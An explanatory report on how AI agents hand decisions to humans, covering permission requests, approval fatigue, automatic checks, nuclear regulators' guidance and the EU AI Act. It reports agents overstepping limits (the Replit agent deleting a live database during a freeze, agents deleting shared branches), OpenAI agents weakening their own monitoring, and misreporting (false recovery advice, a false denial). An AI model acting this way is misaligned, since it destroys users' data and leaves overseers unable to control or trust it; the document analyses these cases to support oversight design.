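Some of the figures that Waymo keeps secret have public equivalents for software agents. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typed commands). To fix a bug, it may read files, edit code, run tests and publish the result, which can take dozens of actions. A few of those could destroy data or cost money, so most products ask the user's permission at certain points. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, has counted how often users say yes and tested how often people say yes to something they should refuse.

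### The action as the trigger

A model can be confident that a command will work without having the authority to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job". The agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague, and tried to delete it.

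A confidence threshold might have missed both cases, because the commands themselves were easy. The agent lacked information about what the user wanted, which the user could have supplied. In such cases, *p* in the expected-loss rule is the chance that the user would object to the action, and *q*, the user's own chance of error, should be close to zero if they read the request. Asking takes a few seconds, so even slight doubt justifies it when the possible loss is large.

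Designers often require agents to ask permission before certain types of action, such as deleting data, spending money, sending messages or changing access rights. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example of the last type, in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account.

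In January 2026, Singapore's digital-industry regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to require a person's approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletion, payments and outgoing messages. It also advises approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its task, and lets users set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. It describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every step, the agent asks at significant steps, the agent asks only at critical steps, or a person only observes and may audit the work afterwards.

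Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classed 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked only before those would interrupt its user about eight times per 1,000 actions. The figure is rough, because Claude did the classifying and could not see what happened in the customers' systems. An agent also needs to consider more than reversibility. Taking a shop's website offline for an afternoon is easy to undo, but the shop still loses the sales, which is why the framework lists high stakes separately.

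### What the user can do

Agent products combine several kinds of intervention.

| What the user does | Kind | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects each action | Partial | Before the action | The user may stop reading the requests |
| Pre-approves a list of actions | Partial | Before the task | A broad entry can cover a harmful command |
| Approves, rejects or edits a plan | Partial | Before the agent starts work | The plan may leave out the step that does the damage |
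| Interrupts to correct the agent | Partial | During the work | The user has to be watching |
| Stops the agent | Direct | During the work | The task may be left half done |
| Takes over the browser or the task | Direct | At a sensitive step, or at any time | The user has to know what the agent has already done |

By default, Claude Code originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, varies its rules by action, according to a case study in IMDA's May 2026 version of the framework. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a terminal command can become permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains in plain language what a complicated command will do and what side effects it may have. It can also ask again about a type of command that the user has already approved if a new version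 looks suspicious, such as when a command that used to download documentation now also writes an unexpected file.

The framework suggests letting the user take control to type in passwords and other secrets, so that the agent doesn't handle them. Taking over from a software agent is much easier than taking over a car, because the web page stays still while the user reads it. Pausing is also usually safe for a software agent, since a delay in deleting a file, for example, rarely puts anyone in danger. The May version accordingly advises that an agent should not act if it needs approval and can't reach anyone. A similar default was riskier for Waymo's cars, which it left standing at dark traffic lights, where they could block an ambulance.

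Some products also use software to monitor the agent. OpenAI describes a monitor that checks the whole task for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a related service reviews actions asynchronously, so it may notice a deletion only after it has happened. The guide warns that the service can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

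### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the programming platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze, during which the agent needed his approval to change anything. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 18 July.

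The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version of the database would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. He said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's claim. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause.

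Lemkin was right to require his approval for any change during the freeze, but the rule was only an instruction to the agent, and the software did not enforce it. According to SaaStr, Replit's apps used one database for both testing and live customer data, and users had no way to plan with the agent without putting the live code at risk. A single misjudged command could therefore affect both the live data and the code.

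Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced separate databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's documentation, changes made during development no longer directly alter a published app's live data. This separation is better than a more strongly worded freeze because it works even if the agent ignores or misreads its instructions. For risky actions in general, IMDA likewise recommends blocking the agent's access to the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

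The case rests largely on Lemkin's own posts, although Masad confirmed the deletion. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, records similar complaints from several developers a year later about a much more capable model. These reports show that unauthorised deletions still happen, but their frequency is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks went smoothly.

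### Approval by habit

A permission request works only if the user reads it. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August they accepted 97%. Users rejected 39% of whole plans that the agent presented. People may give a plan more thought because it arrives once, before the work starts, and is written in ordinary language. But many of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach, so they don't prove that people are good at spotting danger.

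The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness either, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work on programming tasks with the agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

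The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers to the check would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed (5%).

Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify making the automatic check, called auto mode, the default on most of its plans. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so a developer guarding a company's database might read more carefully. But the gap is very large, and the decline during a session is what one would expect if the requests wear down attention. The independent programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of such agents, accepts that constant requests do not produce safe behaviour.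 But Willison (2026) points out that the check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose between manual approval and auto mode. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which a mistake would be serious.

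People approved warnings by habit long before language models existed. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. When its software detected certain faults, it paused the treatment and showed a brief error message, and the operator could resume by pressing a single key. "An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents", published by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner in 1993, describes a treatment in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The machine paused after a few seconds and indicated that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the same thing kept happening. After the fifth pause the machine required a full restart, and by then the patient had received a severe overdose.

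The operators were used to frequent faults that had harmed nobody, so pressing the key had become routine. The machine also lacked some of the independent hardware protections of earlier models, which could have prevented an overdose whatever the operator pressed. The display indicated that the patient had received nothing, so it would be unfair to blame the accident on inattention. A permission request that shows a command without its consequences has the same weakness as that display, which is why CodeBuddy's plain-language explanations are useful.

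### Watching instead of approving

Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled altogether.

Experienced users let agents work without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% among beginners to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) The company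 interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Watching an agent works for mistakes that develop gradually, such as rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it protects poorly against a deletion that takes a second. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent damage. Long tasks also make watching harder. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 45 minutes, well past the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could stay vigilant.

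### Whether an agent knows when to ask

The agent could reduce the burden by asking only when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The pattern suggests that the model can gauge its own uncertainty to some extent. But Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from these counts whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments or asked unnecessary questions.

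*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested a trigger of this kind on 500 hard mathematics questions with checkable answers. It used reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and measured uncertainty by the length of that working. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Qwen3 235B, a Chinese open model, got 14 of the 500 questions wrong, or 2.8%. When the system sent a person the 7.5% of questions with the longest working, the error rate on the rest fell below 1%. The 38 or so questions sent to the person must therefore have included about ten of the model's 14 errors. The model would have answered most of the others correctly, but that much unneeded review is acceptable for a high-stakes task. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it passed on a fifth of the questions. OpenAI's o3 did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect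 that OpenAI had optimised the length of o3's working in a way that made it less informative. A developer who relies on the length of a model's working would therefore have to test it again with every new model.

The study assumed that the person answers every question instantly and correctly. Suppose instead that the person gets a share *h* of the deferred questions wrong, and that the model's error rate on the rest is 1%. The combined error rate is then

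0.925 × 0.01 + 0.075 × *h*,

which is below the original 2.8% only if *h* is less than 0.25. An expert could well miss a quarter of questions this hard. Zellinger and Thomson recognise the problem. They consider learning to defer impractical for such large models, and suggest choosing the expert to suit the model, by testing candidates only on the kind of question it finds difficult.

They also tried putting a faster, weaker model in front, which answered the easy questions itself and sent those it was unlikely to answer correctly straight to the person. With the two open models, this cut the average response time by nearly 40% but lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points, which makes it a poor choice where errors are serious.

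A mathematics question has one right answer, and a model that struggles to find it tends to write more. An agent can delete the wrong branch without any such struggle. Uncertainty can therefore be an additional trigger for asking permission, but it should not replace triggers based on the action itself. An agent that is about to delete something should ask first, even if it reached the decision with almost no working.

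### Permission read into an instruction

An agent may also fail to ask because it believes it already has permission. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents from that month in which agents doing internal programming work had weakened the systems that monitor them. According to *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

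OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC report, adds that the company thinks the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly. OpenAI is also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Two incidents are too few to show which explanation is right. The answer matters less than it might seem for the design of hand-overs, because in either case the agent failed to ask when it should have.

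Automatic checks can make the same mistake. Anthropic examined the harmful actions that an early version of its check had let through and found that, in most cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Nor does approving one action give permission for similar ones later. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

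A sensible rule is that general instructions never authorise an agent to change its own permissions or monitoring. Anthropic's check already has rules against disabling logs or altering the agent's permission settings. The strongest version of the rule puts these controls out of the agent's reach, as OpenAI is now trying to do by making its monitoring harder to disable. The false denial and the Replit agent's wrong advice about recovery are also good reasons to verify what happened from system records rather than the agent's account.

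### How often to ask

Asking for permission less often saves the person's attention, which the power-grid competition treated as a budget, but it also means that they never see some harmful actions. This trade-off was steep in Anthropic's early tests of its automatic check. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered the flagged actions. After both stages, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of harmful ones.

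Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful, and that a person reviews whatever the check flags.

| The person reviews | Requests | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 10, or 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Actions the fast filter flags | About 860 | 9.3, or 1 in 92 | 0.7 |
| Actions both stages flag | About 48 | 8.3, or 1 in 6 | 1.7 |

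A person who reviews every action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as the testers did, stops 1.4 of the ten. With the shortest list, the same person would do as well by catching only 16.4% of the harmful actions on it. They would probably catch far more than that, because one in six requests on the list is a real danger, but nobody has tested this. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real harmful actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but even at 30% the person would need to catch only about a fifth of the harmful actions that reached them.

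Auto mode asks the user even less often. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. This resembles the drilling system's safe mode, which hands the well to the driller once automatic recovery has failed. Counting blocks is a sensible trigger because repeated blocks are a sign that the agent has misunderstood its task, but it doesn't protect against a harmful action that the check lets through.

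For most programming work, the evidence favours an automatic check that makes few requests over asking about everything. The case is weaker for a live database or a payment system, where one missed action in six could be intolerable. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment showed that people do this badly when approval is routine, so the advice is consistent with that result only if such reviews are rare enough to get real attention. Running the agent without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, as Willison prefers, would help more than either method.

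Where approval remains, an organisation can check whether it works. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond, because very few refusals or very quick answers may mean that nobody is reading the requests. Both measures are ambiguous, since refusals are also rare when the agent works well, and simple requests take little time to review. An organisation can get clearer evidence by occasionally planting a dangerous request that cannot take effect, as Anthropic's researchers did. Neely's proposal to mix known errors into reviewers' work follows the same idea, which is easier to carry out here than in a clinic because only the text of the request has to change.

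## What nuclear regulators and the EU AI Act require

A company that uses a programming agent can decide which actions need a person's approval. For nuclear plants, and for many uses of AI in the European Union, public authorities want to make some of those decisions before anyone switches the system on. Nuclear regulators consider how serious an AI failure would be and whether a person could check the output in time. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses and requires that people be able to oversee all of them.

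### Four regions

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC). It is neither guidance nor a requirement, and if one regulator accepts an AI system, the other two may still refuse it. But all three license reactors, so a company that wants to use AI in a reactor has good reason to prepare answers to the questions the paper raises.

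The paper sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would affect safety or security, and by how autonomous the AI is.

| | AI informs or assists a person's decision | AI acts, with a person supervising or with little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no direct effect on safety | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as control and protection algorithms optimised by AI |

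Regions three and four differ in whether a person has time to check the AI system's output before it takes effect. If a system proposes a new inspection interval for a reactor's emergency pumps, engineers can spend weeks checking the proposal before anyone acts on it, so it belongs in region three. A similar model that adjusts the reactor's controls every second belongs in region four, because a person could in principle check each adjustment, but not before it takes effect.

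In region three, the company needs a thorough check, because an error could stay hidden until the pumps are needed. If several reactors use the same tool, they could all have the same hidden error. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier systems have to limit the damage when it doesn't, because a human check cannot be the main protection.

Nuclear reactors already follow Bainbridge's advice to match the response to the speed of the failure. Their protection systems shut them down when a measurement passes a fixed limit, without waiting for an operator. The regulators call this automation rather than autonomy because the system follows preset rules.

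A tool's autonomy is only a rough guide to how long people have to check its advice. TenneT's operators have an evening to study a switching plan, but they might have only a minute if the software suggested the same plan while lines were failing one after another. The software would still only be giving advice, but nobody could check it properly. A plant should therefore classify a tool by the shortest time a person might have to check its advice, not the usual time.

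### A maintenance tool and a reactor

The paper's main example is an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine, the machine that turns steam into electricity, and works out which maintenance tasks the plant could do less often. The tool looks harmless because the turbine is not a safety system and engineers have plenty of time to review each suggestion.

If the tool cuts too much, the turbine may start to trip (shut itself down) without good reason. This can force the reactor to shut down too, and each shutdown relies on the reactor's safety systems to work. A key principle for the regulators is that a plant should not put needless demands on those systems.

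Suppose, using invented numbers, that the turbine causes one reactor shutdown every two years and the safety systems fail once in 100,000 shutdowns. The safety systems would then fail once every 200,000 years on average. If less maintenance raises the number of shutdowns to two a year, the average falls to one failure every 50,000 years. The risk quadruples even though the AI never touched the safety systems and they are as reliable as before.

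A person who approved each suggestion separately could easily miss this, because skipping one inspection of one valve may be reasonable and the harm comes from all the skipped inspections combined. The reviewer would also need to track how often the turbine trips over several years, which isn't part of approving a schedule change. The regulators warn that existing engineering practice may not reveal such indirect effects.

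### When the consequences are too great

The regulators write that the consequences of failure in some applications may be so high that it would be "very challenging to justify" using AI at all. They do not name these applications or ban any, and they acknowledge that better methods of analysis might one day show that an AI system is reliable enough.

They have reason to be cautious because, according to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. The expected-loss rule depends on that probability, *p*, and is most sensitive to small differences in it when the stakes are very high.

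A plant can partly avoid the problem by limiting what the AI can do. Suppose an AI system sets a valve, and a simple conventional controller blocks any position outside 40% to 60% open. Engineers then have to show that every position in that range is safe, which is much easier than showing that the AI will always choose well. The regulators favour this approach, along with several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single part.

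The nuclear regulators accept that an AI system may sometimes be a safer choice than a person. For example, workers handle radioactive material through gloves built into a sealed cabinet called a glove box. An AI-controlled robot might damage the cabinet, but that risk could be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping workers away from the radiation.

Where people do supervise AI, the regulators want designers to work out how the person or the AI will recognise that the person should step in, and how control will pass to them. They also ask when and how the AI can have control back, which hand-over rules often neglect. Returning control too early, with the original fault still there, could cause a second hand-over minutes later.

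Reactor operators may find AI hard to supervise. They can memorise the logic of a conventional control circuit and usually recognise when it misbehaves, and they learn to trust their instruments because these are reliable and predictable. If they can't see how an AI system works, they might distrust everything it does or stop checking it. The regulators suggest that operators may need new displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance, but they give no value at which such an alarm should sound.

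### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is binding law. An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways.

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product regulated by other EU safety laws, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is when the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

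For critical infrastructure, the list covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify.

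The cases in the earlier sections would fall in quite different places.

| AI system | Probable status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Software that reads medical scans | High-risk if the medical-device rules require an outside assessment |
| Level 3 cars and driverless taxis | Article 14, the rule on human oversight, does not apply directly; vehicle law has to take up its requirements |
| Tools for grid operators | High-risk only if they are safety components |
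| Drilling software | Not among the listed uses |
| Programming agents | High-risk only if someone uses them for a listed purpose |

A company's own choices can make the last row apply to it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation that builds an agent for a high-risk purpose, or uses a general-purpose tool for one, may legally become the system's "provider" and take on the developer's duties, including designing human oversight.

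The line between high-risk and other AI systems is hardest to draw for the grid. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but regulators will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status for infrastructure.

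The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the drafts, classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. An engineer could reasonably describe the same product either way.

The Commission also gives software that warns a control room of a coming outage as an example outside the high-risk class, partly because a wrong warning does not create an outage. That reason covers false alarms but not missing or late warnings, which were a problem even for the best agents in the 2021 power-grid competition.

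The Commission also excludes predictive maintenance, because it is one precaution among several and the infrastructure can operate safely without it. The nuclear regulators used a very similar tool to show how a minor use can become a safety problem. Both can be right about their own example, since a missed road repair does not usually trigger anything like a reactor shutdown. But the Commission's reasoning depends on the other safety systems remaining in place, and in the turbine example the AI's mistakes put extra strain on those systems.

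The two approaches also treat human involvement differently. In the nuclear model, a use moves from region four to region three if a person can check the output. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that under the Commission's drafts, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by adding an approval button. But the Commission excluded the outage-warning software partly because it only gives an operator more options and does not act by itself, which is hard to reconcile with that principle.

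### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the person must be able to do | What the article leaves open |
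|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | How many anomalies the person has to catch |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness makes the person act differently |
| Interpret the output correctly | How often a misreading is acceptable |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time the person has |
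| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Which state is safe, and for how long |

The requirement in the last row is worded more carefully than the usual call for an off switch. A stop button might not satisfy it if pressing the button left a drill pipe motionless in a blocked hole, or a car stationary in a lane of moving traffic.

The second row is unusual because it writes a psychological finding, automation bias, into law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this bias depends on both a system's design and the setting in which people use it. The provider controls the design, but the organisation using the system decides the workload, the training and how to treat employees who overrule the software. A provider can therefore do everything the article requires and still have its product used by someone who has ten seconds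 for each case.

Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should address automation bias itself instead of awareness of it. Addressing the bias itself seems right. In the heart-sound study, most physicians did not notice that the AI had got worse, and a general warning about automation bias would not have told them when to stop trusting it. An inspector would also find it hard to verify awareness, but could measure how many errors people catch.

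*Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (European Union, 2024) requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Authority and support are useful additions to training, because even a well-trained nurse cannot act as a safeguard without permission to overrule the software.

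### Two people for a face match

The Act goes further for one use, identifying people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independent the two reviewers' mistakes are. Suppose a camera system compares 100,000 passers-by with a watch list and wrongly matches one in 1,000, producing 100 false matches. If one reviewer wrongly confirms a tenth of them, ten people are still wrongly identified. A second reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate would reduce that to one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers see the same picture and perhaps the same high match score.

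The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the check may be missing where an error does the most harm.

### Harm to the environment

The nuclear regulators describe the consequences of a wrong output for people, the plant and the environment. In the AI Act, neither Article 14 nor the definition of a safety component mentions the environment. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the definition refers to people and property.

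The EU AI Act's opening article includes environmental protection among the values the law is meant to protect, and its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents. They would therefore have to report a chemical spill caused by a high-risk system, but the risk of a spill would not by itself make a system high-risk.

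Serious pollution often endangers people or property too, so an AI system that monitors drinking water would qualify. The gap concerns harm to places few people use. For example, a company could comply with Article 14 without giving anyone the means to notice a slow leak into a remote wetland.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties in Article 14 or Article 26 applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons were delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

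| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
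| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The original deadlines were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for the regulated products, so the delays are 16 months and a year respectively. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied.

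Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could use a scan-reading system from early 2028 for many years without Article 14 applying, although medical-device law still would.

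Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the Act's technical standards. A company that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act, so the standard on human oversight may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 14. According to Data Protection Report, three drafts had reached public enquiry by May 2026, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. None covered human oversight, and most of the other standards were still in preparation. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

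### Sorting uses or single decisions

The nuclear paper and the AI Act both classify whole uses of AI, and neither sets a level of uncertainty at which a system must hand a particular decision to a human. The Act's requirement that two people check a biometric match comes closest to a rule for single cases, but it applies to every match, whether the software's confidence score is 60% or 99.9%.

A legal threshold of, say, 95% confidence would mean little unless the model was calibrated, and the right threshold differs from task to task under the expected-loss rule. UN Regulation No. 157 can specify ten seconds because it covers one kind of car on one kind of road, and even its triggers are events rather than confidence levels. Norway's regulator ordered Vår Energi to draw up its own criteria for automated drilling rather than setting them itself.

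Sorting systems by use has drawbacks, however. If a hospital's screening software is high-risk, the Act requires capable overseers but does not help the hospital decide which mammograms need a second reader. Article 14 does not apply to systems outside the high-risk class. A programming agent that a power company uses only to tidy up code probably has no listed purpose, but it could still do great damage if it has access to the company's live systems.

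The nuclear model would handle that agent better, because it is based on the consequences of the AI failing, including indirect ones. It also requires far more work from the regulator. Specialists can examine how a turbine tool affects the rest of the plant at each of a few hundred reactors, but no authority could do that for every AI product sold in Europe. A fixed list at least lets a company know in advance which rules it faces. The list would work better if the Act classified agents by what they can access as well as by their purpose.

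### The moral crumple zone

A requirement for human oversight can also make things worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adds that this can keep a faulty system in use, because everyone regards the failure as that person's mistake.

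The Tempe crash partly fits the idea. The operator pleaded guilty while Uber faced no criminal charges, although Uber's design choices had made the crash more likely. But she had not been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. The criticism is strongest when the person did the job as well as anyone could have, like the Therac-25 operator, who relied on a misleading display.

On paper, the AI Act places its duties on companies. The provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to give overseers training and authority, so an overseer's lack of either would be evidence against the companies. Article 14 also treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, are met, not to replace those requirements. But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the person who clicked "approve",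 and an approval record is the easiest evidence to find after an accident.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law overlooks how much "human in the loop" arrangements differ, and they distinguish three kinds. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the system continue or stop it. In an endpoint action, the system does its part and then a person makes the final choice. In an involved interaction, the system asks the person several questions along the way, and the answers can change the result. For example, a route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, a choice of several routes, or a conversation about where to go and when to stop.

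They expect trivial monitoring to be especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and see the most potential in involved interaction, because each question a person asks reveals something about what the system is doing. But responsibility is harder to assign when the person and the system have shaped the result together. Lawmakers may therefore have to choose between ensuring that someone understands the decision and making someone clearly answerable for it.

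The analysis is mathematical and treats the person as a source of answers, an acknowledged simplification. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to one choice from a list of 1,048,576 options, but no human could use the list. Fatigue also counts against the preferred arrangement. Claude Code's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as they received more requests, so more questions help only if people keep thinking about their answers.

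### Defining and testing oversight

Defining when human oversight is effective can help keep it from becoming a formality. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. The AI Act covers understanding and power fairly well. It does less to address self-control, which a tired reviewer loses first, or motives, which a manager can distort by rewarding reviewers for speed.

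Another proposal is to keep records of how each decision was made. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that an approval step does not prove that oversight was effective. It asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a doctor overruled an AI recommendation, what the doctor saw, how confident the model was, which version produced the answer and whether the doctor could have intervened. Such records would help protect an overseer from unfair blame by revealing a misleading screen or a missing option, but they would not show how often the overseer misses a wrong recommendation.

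In the MASAI trial, radiologists often overruled the software's flags, and the combination worked well. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is therefore too sweeping when it objects that there is no evidence that human oversight works. But the radiologists were mostly experienced specialists with time to look at each image, and their success does not carry over to a programmer answering the fiftieth permission request of the day.

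The evidence therefore supports requiring a test for each product and setting. The European standard could require providers to run a planted-error test like the one Neely proposes, with the workload and time they recommend, and report the results. Deployers could repeat the test with their own staff. By that measure, Claude Code's permission requests would count as a weak safeguard, even if a company documented its approvals well. The test would also give designers an estimate of *q*, which is required for the expected-loss rule but isn't provided by the nuclear paper or Article 14.
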